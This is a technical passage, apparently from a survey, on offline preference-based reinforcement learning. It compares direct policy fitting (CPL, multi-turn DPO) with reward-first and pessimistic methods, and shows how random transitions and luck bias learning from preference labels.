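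It is also doubtful that PPL outperformed CPL because its account of the judge is more accurate. Cho and colleagues largely followed CPL's labelling procedure, which uses a fully trained agent's value estimates instead of human judgements, so the labels seem to reflect the optimal advantage that CPL assumes. When the behaviour policies were treated as deterministic, PPL did only slightly worse on homogeneous data. In that version, its score contains the same log-probabilities as CPL's, but with weights that rise from 1 to 2 over the first $L$ steps. For a long segment and a small $L$, this is close to doubling $\beta$. Much of the gain on homogeneous data may therefore come from the weighting. On heterogeneous data, treating the policies as deterministic reduced performance much more, which is better evidence that knowing which policy produced each segment helps.

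A human judge who watches a short segment sees the actions in it but would rarely know what the same policy would have done next. The judge may imagine a competent continuation, as in the optimal advantage, or infer from a clumsy segment that more clumsiness will follow.

### Teaching people how to judge

So far the question has been which model describes people best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to make people follow whichever model the algorithm assumes. They leave the rewards as they are and change only how people use them to compare segments. They tried three interventions:

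- **Showing the numbers.** People saw the computed regret or partial return of each segment while they judged it. Their choices came close to the intended model. This is only a proof of concept, because anyone who can compute these numbers already knows the reward.
- **Training.** The researchers taught people to apply one of the models. This also brought their choices close to it. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer conformed to either model, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.
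- **Changing the question.** The researchers changed only the wording of the question that people answered about each pair. This moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

These results make it less likely that one preference model describes all labellers. The same person, with the same goals, can label the same pair differently depending on their training and the question they are asked. Someone about to collect labels for CPL should therefore ask labellers which segment shows better decisions, and check that the wording has the intended effect. If the labels have already been collected, the instructions given to the labellers are useful evidence about which loss to choose, so they are worth keeping with the data.

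### Telling the models apart

A direct test would show people pairs of segments for which the models make different predictions. The table gives the segment that each model predicts people will prefer.

| Pair | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret (optimal advantage) | Regret (PPL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same return, but one ends closer to the goal | Neither | The closer one | The closer one | Usually the closer one |
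| Same decision, but one has a lucky outcome | The lucky one | The lucky one | Neither | Neither |
| Same segment, but one comes from a driver known to be worse | Neither | Neither | Neither | The better driver's |

The delivery game covered the first row. The second row requires random transitions and is the most important for deciding whether to read preferences as judgements of returns or of decisions. The judges would need to know the odds, because otherwise they might mistake a lucky outcome for a good decision. For the third row, the experimenter would need to tell the judges who was driving and that the same driver would continue afterwards. It would be best to run all three tests with neutral wording and without training, then repeat them with experts in their own field, since a clinician may judge treatments differently from the way a volunteer judges a delivery van.

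One could also measure how much luck counts, instead of assuming that it counts fully or not at all. In a game with known rewards and random transitions, give each segment the score

$$\sum_h A^*(s_h,a_h)+\kappa\times\text{luck term}$$

and estimate $\kappa$ from people's choices. A value near 0 would support the regret model, and a value near 1 would mean that people compare changes in expected return. If $\kappa$ came out at 0.5, people would be giving half credit for luck, and CPL would learn to favour some actions merely because they had turned out well in the log.

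## Learning the reward first and handling the dynamics explicitly

If people give credit for luck, a learner can still use their labels by treating them as judgements of how each run turned out. It can estimate a reward for every state and action from these labels, then find which actions lead to the most reward on average.

The parcel robot shows the appeal of this two-stage method. Suppose the judge compares runs by their returns, so that a clean short run beats a fall by 10 and the long way by 1. A reward of 10 for handing over the parcel, −1 for going the long way and 0 for everything else explains both differences. The two short runs, which had the same log-ratio score under every policy, now have different returns because one ends in the hall and the other on the floor. In the log, the robot slips on a fifth of its short trips. Averaging over those slips gives expected returns of 8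 for the short way and 9 for the long way, so the learner chooses the long way, even though the judge usually prefers a clean short run to it.

A separate reward also remains useful when the environment changes. In summer, when the robot slips only 5% of the time, the short way is worth 9.5 and becomes the better choice. Someone who has logged some summer trips can recompute the policy using the reward learned from the winter labels. Fitting a policy directly to those labels does not produce a separate reward to reuse.

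But the second stage cannot rely on the cancellation. The value of a new policy is

$$J(\pi;r,P)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

and each $p_\pi(\tau)$ contains the transition probabilities along its path, with no second policy in a denominator to remove them. The learner has to find out where the new policy's actions lead. It could reweight the logged runs by their trajectory ratios, as in importance sampling, but that requires the behaviour policy's probabilities and becomes very noisy for long trajectories. The methods in this section learn from the logged transitions instead.

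The labels also have to show how large the reward differences are, because averaging over luck means weighing outcomes against each other. If a delivery is worth $b$, the short way is worth $0.8b$ on average and the long way $b-1$, so the long way is better only when $b$ is above 5. A judge who compares a clean short run with a fall picks the clean run 98.2% of the time if $b=4$ and 99.995% of the time if $b=10$. Even with $b=4$, there is a 16% chance that the judge picks the clean run in all 100 of 100 such comparisons. The learner might then rank the two runs correctly without being able to determine which route is better.

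### The worst case that still fits the data

A learner that maximises an estimated value tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. The usual remedy is pessimism. The learner scores each policy by its value under the least favourable combination of reward and transition model that fit the data reasonably well, then picks the policy with the highest score.

Zhan and colleagues do this in four steps when the dynamics are unknown:

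1. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the observed labels most probable.
2. Fit the transition probabilities for each step by maximum likelihood, using the logged transitions from both trajectories in every pair.
3. Build a confidence set around each fit. The set $\mathcal R$ contains every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a margin $\zeta$ of the best one, and $\mathcal P$ does the same for transition models.
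4. Choose the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R,\;P\in\mathcal P}\Big(J(\pi;r,P)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\nu}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

The last term is the average reward under a fixed distribution of trajectories $\nu$, which is unrelated to the KL penalty's $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Labels constrain only differences between returns, so the worst-case reward of a single trajectory would partly reflect an arbitrary offset. Subtracting the average makes the objective a difference that the labels do constrain. Zhan and colleagues recommend taking $\nu$ from one side of the logged pairs. If the transitions are known, this choice also ensures, with high probability, that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour that produced those trajectories.

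To illustrate pessimism, suppose the robot's building also has a lift. Taking it carries no penalty, but a robot that gets stuck in it receives a reward of 0. The log contains 100 trips by each of the old routes and two by the lift. For simplicity, assume the rewards are known, and let $\zeta=2$ for each route.

| Route | Trips | Failures | Best estimate of value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
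| Short way | 100 | 20 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Long way | 100 | 0 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Lift | 2 | 0 | 10 | 3.7 |

If the lift works with probability $p$, two successes in a row have probability $p^2$. The confidence set therefore contains every $p$ with $2\log p\ge-2$, so the lowest value in it is 0.37. For the long way, the same calculation with 100 successes gives 0.98. The pessimistic learner takes the long way, although the best estimates favour the lift. After 16 lift trips without a failure, the lift's worst case would rise above the long way's 8.8 and the learner would switch. If the lift is in fact perfectly reliable, the learner loses a point per run until it switches. An offline learner cannot collect more trips, so it never switches and loses the point on every run.

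With a KL penalty at $\beta=10$, the robot took the long way only 52% of the time, and that share would have been the same however many long trips the log contained. A pessimistic learner can take the long way every time, because the log covers that route well.

Zhan and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, but they need to estimate the dynamics only one step at a time. They acknowledge that the algorithm's fourth step is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the confidence sets with penalty terms, but did not test the algorithm in experiments.

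Whether the learner needs a model of the dynamics depends on what the judge compares. Zhan and colleagues also consider a judge who compares two actions in the same state by their optimal advantages. The learner fits these advantages by maximum likelihood and chooses the action with the highest one. It needs no transition model, because the optimal advantage already averages over what might happen next.

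### A critic in place of a model

A full transition model may be hard to learn. For a patient in intensive care, it would have to predict every vital sign and laboratory value. A critic $f_h(s,a)$ predicts only one number, the expected future reward of the current policy $\pi$ after action $a$. The correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[Q^\pi_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big],$$

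where $Q(s',\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the policy's actions in $s'$.

The right-hand side contains $P$, but the learner does not need an explicit model of $P$, because each logged transition is a sample from it. In 80 of the 100 short trips, the next state is the hall, which is worth 10, and in the other 20 it is the floor, which is worth 0. The single number that best fits these 100 targets by least squares is their mean, 8, so the learner finds the value of the short way without explicitly estimating the slip probability. It doesn't matter which policy chose the short way in the log, since $P$ depends only on the state and the action.

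OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), by Ren and Xie, combines such a critic with a learned reward and pessimism. It starts from a uniformly random policy and repeats two operations. In the first, it chooses a critic $f$ and a per-step reward $r$ together, by minimising

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+w\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{BE}_h(f,r)+w\,L(r),$$

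where $\mathbb E_{\text{log}}$ is an average over the log and $w$ is a positive weight. The loss $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward fits the labels. In the basic version each trajectory comes with a number $Y$, a possibly noisy measurement of its return, and $L(r)$ is the average of $(Y-\sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h))^2$. This is ordinary regression, except that the learner sees only the total for each run and has to infer the rewards of the single steps.

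$\mathrm{BE}_h$ is the Bellman error, which measures how far the critic is from satisfying the Bellman equation. With the target $y_h=r_h(s_h,a_h)+f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},\pi)$, it is

$$\mathrm{BE}_h=\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[(f_h(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\big]-\min_g\,\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[(g(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\big].$$

The subtraction removes the error caused by luck. On the short trips, the correct critic has an average squared error of 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16, purely because the floor is slippery. No other prediction does better, so the second term is also 16 and the Bellman error is 0. A critic that predicts 9 has an average squared error of 17 and a Bellman error of 1. Without the subtraction, the learner could reduce the 16 by wrongly giving the hall and the floor about the same value.

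The first sum in the objective makes the method pessimistic. It compares the critic's values for the policy's actions with its values for the logged actions, and minimising it lowers the values for the policy's actions. The Bellman error counteracts this in proportion to the amount of data. In the lift example, with $w=10$ and everything else held fixed, a policy that always takes the long way gets a value of 8.95 instead of 9, but a policy that always takes the lift gets 5 instead of 10. The method uses no explicit confidence set. Because the learner chooses $r$ and $f$ together, the reward can shift in the same way wherever the labels allow it.

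The second operation updates the policy by multiplying each action's probability by $e^{f_h(s,a)/\eta}$ and rescaling, where $\eta$ controls the size of the change. After many rounds, OPAC returns all the policies. A robot using it would pick one at random at the start of each run and follow it for the whole run.

With preference labels, only the loss $L(r)$ changes. It becomes the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference between the estimated returns of the two trajectories in a pair as the score difference. The other two terms use the individual trajectories from all the pairs.

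One disadvantage of a critic is that it evaluates only one policy under one reward, so OPAC has to refit it every round, whereas one transition model can evaluate any number of policies. Ren and Xie also have to assume that the available critics can at least approximately represent the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every candidate reward and policy. Like Zhan and colleagues, they prove how their algorithm's error shrinks as the log grows, and the quality of these guarantees depends on how well the log covers good behaviour.

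### Learned models in practice

Pace and colleagues approximate the worst-case rule with neural networks. They train several transition models and several reward models, each on a different resample of the data, and use disagreement between the models to measure uncertainty. At each step, they average the predicted rewards and subtract two penalties, one proportional to the largest disagreement about the reward and the other to the largest disagreement about the next state. They then train the policy to maximise this penalised reward using the average transition model, and larger penalties make the policy more cautious.

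Their system, Sim-OPRL, also uses the transition model to decide what to ask the judge. For each reward model, it computes a policy that would do well if that model were correct and that avoids states where the transition models disagree. It then simulates runs of these policies and asks the judge about the pair of runs on which the reward models disagree most. The questions therefore concern behaviour that might be optimal, and the judge spends no time comparing bad runs. The table gives the number of labels needed to get within 20 points of the optimum on a 100-point scale.

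| Task | Most uncertain logged pairs | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Runs in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment, simulated | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The sepsis result is the most impressive, with about a third of the labels. But a method that could try actions in the environment needed only 75, as the last column shows, so the imperfect model still increased the number of labels needed. In the small test problem, Pace and colleagues also found that a smaller log increased the number of labels required, and that removing the pessimism about transitions made the final policy worse. A log of purely optimal behaviour also caused problems because it had too little variety to learn the reward from.

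Someone whose preference labels are already fixed can use the cautious objective but cannot choose which questions to ask. Someone who can still consult a clinician can ask about simulated histories, which avoids showing real patients' records. But a simulated patient may do something no real patient would, and a label for that history could be of little use.

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a transition model when there are few labels and no more can be collected. It simulates pairs of runs and labels them with its own reward models. Three reward models evaluate each pair, and the pair enters the training data only if their average confidence is high (above 85% or 95%, depending on the task) and their predictions are close together. The policy itself learns from the logged transitions, so errors in the simulated runs can affect it only through the reward.

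The experiments started from 100 labels and compared the results with published scores for 2,000. The learning algorithms were CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the log, and IQL, which avoids evaluating such actions. MuJoCo is a set of simulated walking and running robots, and Adroit is a simulated hand. Scores are averages over six data sets, on a scale where an expert gets 100.

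| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| MuJoCo, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Adroit, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Adroit, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

LEASE recovers most of the missing performance in three rows but almost none in the second row. The second row's shortfall comes mainly from two data sets that contain expert runs, on which LEASE scored 55.9 and 60.2, compared with 94.3 and 91.0 for the version with 2,000 labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulated runs added little because the expert data were so narrow.

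The self-made labels contain no new information about what the judge wants. If all three reward models share a mistake, they will give the same wrong label with high confidence, and selection will keep it. On three Adroit data sets, selection raised the average accuracy of these labels from 85.4% to 87.4%. (The paper's text reports gains of up to 6.9% on single data sets, but its table does not support this.) Without selection, however, the extra data made the reward model less accurate than one trained on the 100 labels alone.

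These benchmarks are also relatively easy. With only 20 labels, LEASE using CQL still scored 63.6 on MuJoCo, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the rewards. It would be risky to expect 20 or 100 labels to be enough for a judgement as complicated as a clinician's.

### Which step gets the credit

Labels for whole trajectories do not determine how the reward is divided between the steps. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a choice between a gamble that ends well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time, and a safe option that is better on average. Their data contain four labels. In two, a winning gamble beats the safe option, in one a winning gamble beats a losing one, and in one the safe option beats a losing gamble. An ordinary reward model gives part of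 the credit for each win to the decision to gamble. When trained with 500 different random seeds, it rated gambling above the safe option almost half the time, although it always predicted all four labels correctly.

Their remedy, hindsight preference learning (HPL), makes the reward of an action depend on what happened afterwards. The reward model can then learn that gambling was good when followed by a win and bad when followed by a loss. To get a single reward for the action, HPL averages over the futures that might follow it:

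$$r(s,a)=\mathbb E_{z\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a\mid z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a compressed description of the next several steps. A generative model, trained on the large unlabelled part of the log, produces the descriptions and their probabilities. Since 90% of gambles in that log end badly, gambling gets a low reward. HPL consistently rated the safe choice higher in the same 500-seed test.

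Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary reward model's mistake need not lead to a bad policy. Suppose the model gives gambling 3 points too many and each of the two states that can follow it 3 points too few. The errors cancel within every run, so a planner that adds up the rewards in each run and weights the totals by the correct probabilities will still make the right decision. Misplaced credit does harm when the second stage discounts later rewards, looks only a few steps ahead or estimates values badly.

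Misestimating the odds is a more serious danger. Among the labelled runs in this example, three of the five gambles are wins, because someone chose the pairs. A learner that used only those runs to estimate the dynamics would set the chance of winning at 60%. A two-stage method should therefore estimate the transitions from runs that nobody selected by outcome. OPAC can use the labelled runs for this because Ren and Xie assume that the pairs are random draws from the behaviour policy.

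HPL averages over futures that depend on how the behaviour policy continued in the log, as well as on chance. If the logged operators usually failed to follow up on a good opening move, HPL will give that move a low reward, even though a better policy would take advantage of it.

The table below gives scores on four standard logs with human labels. All the methods used IQL for the second stage, and the first column of scores shows what IQL achieved with the true reward. IPL has no separate reward model and instead expresses the reward through the critic.

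| Data | True reward | Ordinary reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL | HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 97.4 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 56.1 | 83.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 107.4 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 104.0 |
| Walker, replay | 82.2 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 42.3 | 64.1 |
| Walker, expert | 111.7 | 90.8 | 102.2 | 106.1 | 108.9 |

HPL has the highest score on three of the four, though its lead over Preference Transformer on the first is well within the variation between runs. The physics in these simulators is deterministic, so most of the uncertainty about the future comes from the behaviour policy, and only the gambling example tests whether HPL can handle random outcomes.

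### Objections from the side of direct fitting

The strongest objection from advocates of direct fitting is that the learned reward may contain substantial errors in complex tasks, and the second stage then optimises the policy for those errors. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for the growing interest in methods such as DPO, although their own method, LEASE, learns a reward. The main reply is pessimism, which reduces the harm when the learner can tell which parts of its reward are uncertain but does not help against an error that all the candidate rewards share.

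Direct fitting does not remove such errors either. A directly fitted policy implies a reward, its log-ratio score, which can be wrong about actions that the labels do not cover. In the earlier example with three actions, CPL's basic loss was just as low for a policy that mostly chose the action nobody had compared. Someone can at least inspect a separate reward for mistakes before training a policy on it.

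Transition models add another source of error, which grows with the length of a simulated run. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps produces a 100-step run without a mistake only 37% of the time. A critic learns from real transitions instead of simulated runs, but errors in its value estimates for later steps still enter the targets for earlier ones. Fitting the policy directly avoids both problems only if the method's own assumptions hold. Multi-turn DPO assumes deterministic transitions, and CPL assumes that judges ignore luck.

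Training in two stages can require larger models and more time, as P-IQL did in the robot-arm experiments. It also adds settings to tune, and an offline learner cannot check them by running the policy. However, the two stages can use different data. Unlabelled trajectories, which are usually far more plentiful than labelled ones, can train a transition model or a critic, but a loss like DPO's cannot use them.

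HPL scored higher than CPL did in the previous section on both replay logs, slightly lower on one expert log and about the same on the other. But the scores come from separate papers, and implementation details can matter more than the choice of method, so they do not show which method is better. On the Hopper replay log, for example, the ordinary reward model scored 11.6 in an earlier paper and 64.3 in Gao and colleagues' own implementation.

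## Random transitions and lucky outcomes

If transitions are deterministic and a judge compares complete runs from the same starting state, a learner with unlimited labels reaches the same policy whether it fits the policy directly, treats the labels as judgements of decisions, or learns a reward first. Random transitions can lead these approaches to different policies, even with unlimited labels.

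For example, suppose an agent chooses once between Safe and Risky. Safe always gives a reward of 7. Risky gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 6. The reward arrives at a second step, where the agent has no choice to make. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and $\beta=1$. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective takes Risky with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^7)\approx 0.27$.

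### Splitting the return

The derivation of multi-turn DPO began with an equation that holds for any transitions: the log-ratio score of a single action equals $Q_h-V_h$. Writing out $Q_h$ and rearranging gives the reward at one step:

$$r(s_h,a_h)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}+V_h(s_h)-\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big].$$

The last term is an average over all the states that might have come next, but the log contains only the one that did. So we add and subtract the value of that state, $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$, and sum over the steps. Most of the values cancel, which leaves

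$$R(\tau)=\underbrace{\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}}_{\text{log-ratio score}}+\underbrace{V_1(s_1)}_{\text{initial value}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck term}}.$$

Xiong and colleagues derive this decomposition for a reward that arrives at the end of the run. (Two of their intermediate equations leave out the coefficient $\beta$, but it is back in the final one.) In the example, the three parts are:

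| Trajectory | Log-ratio score | Initial value | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, pays 10 | −0.62 | 6.62 | +4 | 10 |
| Risky, pays 0 | −0.62 | 6.62 | −6 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.38 | 6.62 | 0 | 7 |

The initial value is the same in every row, so it cancels when we subtract one return from another, but the luck term does not. Multi-turn DPO leaves out the luck term, which is harmless only if that term is zero.

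Xiong and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to limit how large the luck term can be. With probability at least 0.9,

$$|\text{luck}|\le 4\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sigma_h^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the next state's value, given the current state and action. For Risky this variance is $0.6\times4^2+0.4\times6^2=24$, so the bound is 19.6, although the luck in the example never exceeds 6. The bound is loose, but it does show which randomness matters. A tool that prints the time of day gives unpredictable output, yet the luck term stays at zero if the time has no effect on how well the agent can do from there.

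When transitions are deterministic, every $\sigma_h$ is zero, and Xiong and colleagues say their loss is valid only in that case. They write that if a person or another language model supplies the replies, the loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy.

### The same mistake with more labels

A judge who compares returns prefers a winning gamble to Safe 95.3% of the time, because its return is 3 higher, and a losing gamble 0.1% of the time, because its return is 7 lower. On average, Risky therefore wins $0.6\times0.953+0.4\times0.001\approx57\%$ of its comparisons with Safe.

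Direct fitting uses this percentage as the policy's probability of taking Risky. If the policy takes Risky with probability $p$, the difference between the two log-ratio scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the logistic function turns that back into $p$. The loss is therefore lowest at $p=0.57$, about twice the correct probability. The fitted policy earns 6.43 on average, so training has made the agent worse than the reference policy, which tosses a coin and earns 6.5.

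The fitted probability would usually fall between 0.47 and 0.67 with 100 comparisons between Risky and Safe, and between 0.56 and 0.58 with 10,000. More labels therefore make the estimate more precise but don't correct it. Reducing $\beta$ lets the policy move further in the wrong direction. At $\beta=0.1$ the fitted policy takes Risky 95% of the time, while the best policy almost never does.

Luck does lasting damage even though it averages zero over many gambles ($0.6\times4-0.4\times6=0$), because the logistic curve flattens. Risky loses hardly more comparisons when it trails by 7 in return than it would if it trailed by 3, so the labels mostly reflect how often Risky wins and contain very little information about how much it loses by. Luck would average out if the chance of being preferred rose in proportion to the difference in returns.

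A noisier judge therefore causes less bias. Dividing all the payments by ten and setting $\beta=0.1$ leaves the best policy unchanged, with a 0.27 probability of taking Risky. The judge now prefers a winning gamble to Safe only 57% of the time, and a losing one 33% of the time. The curve is almost straight in this range, so the policy learned by direct fitting takes Risky with probability 0.29. The learner would need many more labels for a reliable estimate, but that estimate would be nearly right. The bias is most serious when the judge is decisive, such as a program that checks final answers.

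The bias can also work against the gamble. Suppose Risky pays 20 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is now 8, and the best policy takes it 73% of the time. But it wins only 40% of its comparisons with Safe, so direct fitting takes it 40% of the time. In general, direct fitting overrates options that usually come out slightly ahead but occasionally do very badly, such as a treatment that helps most patients a little and kills a few.

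Things can get worse when the agent acts again after the lucky or unlucky event. Suppose it ends each run with a short report that has no effect on the payment, and both the log and the reference policy almost always use the same standard wording. The fit can now give winning and losing gambles different total scores by making the standard report less probable after a loss. One policy that reproduces the judge's preferences exactly takes Risky 95% of the time and practically never writes the standard report after losing, although nothing was wrong with writing it.

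### Three ways to recover the best policy

Adding the luck term to the scores solves the problem. The predicted probability that the judge prefers a given Risky run to Safe becomes $\sigma\big(\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\text{luck}\big)$. For winning gambles, where luck is +4, this must equal $\sigma(3)$, so $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1$. For losing gambles, where luck is −6, it must equal $\sigma(-7)$, which again gives −1, so both kinds of pair now give $p=0.27$. A known amount added to a score difference is called a margin.

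Labels from a judge who compares optimal advantages would also solve the problem. This judge sees a difference of 1 in favour of Safe whatever the gamble's outcome, and so prefers Risky in 27% of comparisons. Direct fitting gives exactly that probability. CPL relies on labels of this kind.

Learning a reward and planning with it also works, even though the judge still compares returns. From the labels, the learner infers that a winning gamble is worth 3 more than Safe and a losing one 7 less. In the log, 60% of gambles win, so the average difference is $0.6\times3-0.4\times7=-1$, which again gives 0.27. As with the parcel robot, the larger difference is the hard one to measure, because Safe wins almost every comparison with a losing gamble.

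The margin has to match how much credit the labels give for luck. If the judge ignores luck and the learner still adds the margin, the fitted policy takes Risky only 1.5% of the time. Some judges give partial credit for luck, which is the fraction $\kappa$ from the section on judgements of decisions. For $\kappa=0.5$, the policy fitted directly without a margin takes Risky 45% of the time, and it starts to favour Risky over Safe once $\kappa$ passes about 0.64.

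### Changing the odds

There is a shorter route to the multi-turn DPO loss, which is to treat the entire trajectory as one big action and apply the one-decision derivation to it. The optimal distribution over trajectories would then be

$$p^*(\tau)\propto p_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

| Trajectory | Reference policy | Reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
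| Risky, pays 10 | 0.30 | 0.923 | 0.16 |
| Risky, pays 0 | 0.20 | 0.00003 | 0.11 |
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.077 | 0.73 |

In the reweighted column, 99.997% of gambles pay off. The agent can choose how often to gamble, but it can't change the odds, so no policy produces this column. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the general point, for a closely related problem, that when transitions are random, the best distribution over whole paths may not split into a policy and the true transition probabilities.

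The shortcut is valid when transitions are deterministic. Each sequence of actions then leads to exactly one trajectory, so reweighting trajectories is the same as reweighting sequences of actions, which a policy can do. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this argument for software engineering. It adds that the learned and reference policies can produce the same set of trajectories because they act in the same environment. When transitions are random, being able to produce the same trajectories isn't enough. Both policies can produce winning and losing gambles, but the reweighted distribution also requires a different proportion of wins to losses.

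Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where the reweighting goes wrong. In this framework, one imagines that each step has some probability of being "optimal", proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and asks what the agent probably did given that all the steps were optimal. Exact inference gives the reweighted distribution above. The calculation runs backwards from the last step, like the one for the best policy, but it treats the next state differently:

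$$\text{Exact inference: }\;Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{V(s')/\beta}\big],\qquad\text{Best policy: }\;Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big].$$

In exact inference, one very good possible outcome dominates the average. Risky gets the value $\log(0.6e^{10}+0.4)\approx9.49$ instead of 6, and an agent that acted on this value would choose it 92% of the time. Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can influence the transitions. An agent with that influence would prevent the bad outcomes of risky actions. He corrects the error by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and optimising only the policy, which restores the ordinary average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and correction.

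Researchers had met this problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Many policies can match a set of demonstrations equally well, and an early method chose among them by maximising the entropy of the distribution, which means making it as random as the demonstrations allow. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, argue that this is unsuitable when states are revealed one at a time. An agent doesn't know what the next state will be when it acts, so the future state cannot influence the action. They replace the usual entropy with causal entropy, in which each action depends only on the states and earlier actions up to that point:

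$$-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_h\log\pi(a_h\mid s_1,\dots,s_h,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})\Big].$$

Maximising it leads to a recursion that averages the values of the possible next states, as the best policy's recursion does.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total thus rewards the agent for actions with uncertain results. Suppose Risky and Safe both always paid 7, but Risky still led to one of two rooms with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. This random transition has an entropy of 0.67, so an agent that maximised reward plus whole-trajectory entropy would choose Risky 66% of the time. With causal entropy, it would choose each option equally often. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the amount added by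 the transitions "bonus entropy".

The two kinds of entropy are equal when transitions are deterministic, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) restricts the simple exponential formula for trajectories to deterministic environments and gives a separate formula for random ones.

Multi-turn DPO makes a different mistake from exact inference. Its value functions average correctly over the next state, and its target is the best policy. But its last stage compares scores that exclude luck with labels that were affected by it, so it gives Risky 57% rather than 92%. The log-ratio score cannot express the judge's returns, so the fit is a compromise, as it was for Gopalan and colleagues when the policy had too few parameters. The compromise depends on which pairs are in the data. Keeping only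 the gambles that paid off would have raised the fitted probability to 95%.

### A parallel failure in return-conditioned learning

Another family of offline methods has the same problem when rewards are known. Decision Transformer and similar methods learn to predict the logged agent's action from the state and the return the agent went on to receive. At test time, the user sets a high target return and the agent follows the predicted actions. In the example, the logged agent chose Risky in every run with a return of 10. With a target of 10, the new agent will therefore always choose Risky and get 6 on average.

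*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that this approach reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that a run achieved it gives no extra information about how the transitions turned out. The paper's method, ESPER, groups the logged runs by what the agent did rather than by how the transitions turned out. It labels each run with its group's average return and learns to choose actions given that average. In the example, all Risky runs would get the label 6 and all Safe runs 7, so an agent given a target of 7 would choose Safe.

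One experiment compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, which learns values, on three tasks with random transitions. The best possible average score is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a sliding-tile puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling result agrees with the algebra. The other two rows show that learning values does not guarantee success, since CQL did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four. A method that correctly averages over luck in principle can still estimate the averages badly. ESPER needs returns, so a learner with only preferences would first have to estimate a reward.

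### What the remedies need

Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network, estimating the luck term from it and using the estimate as a margin. They leave this to future work. The learner doesn't need an explicit transition model, because the luck at one step is

$$r(s_h,a_h)+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-Q_h(s_h,a_h),$$

which a critic and a reward model can supply. But the log contains no rewards, so the learner has to estimate them from the labels first. By then it has given up most of the simplicity of direct fitting. Xiong and colleagues themselves remark that the line between direct preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less clear.

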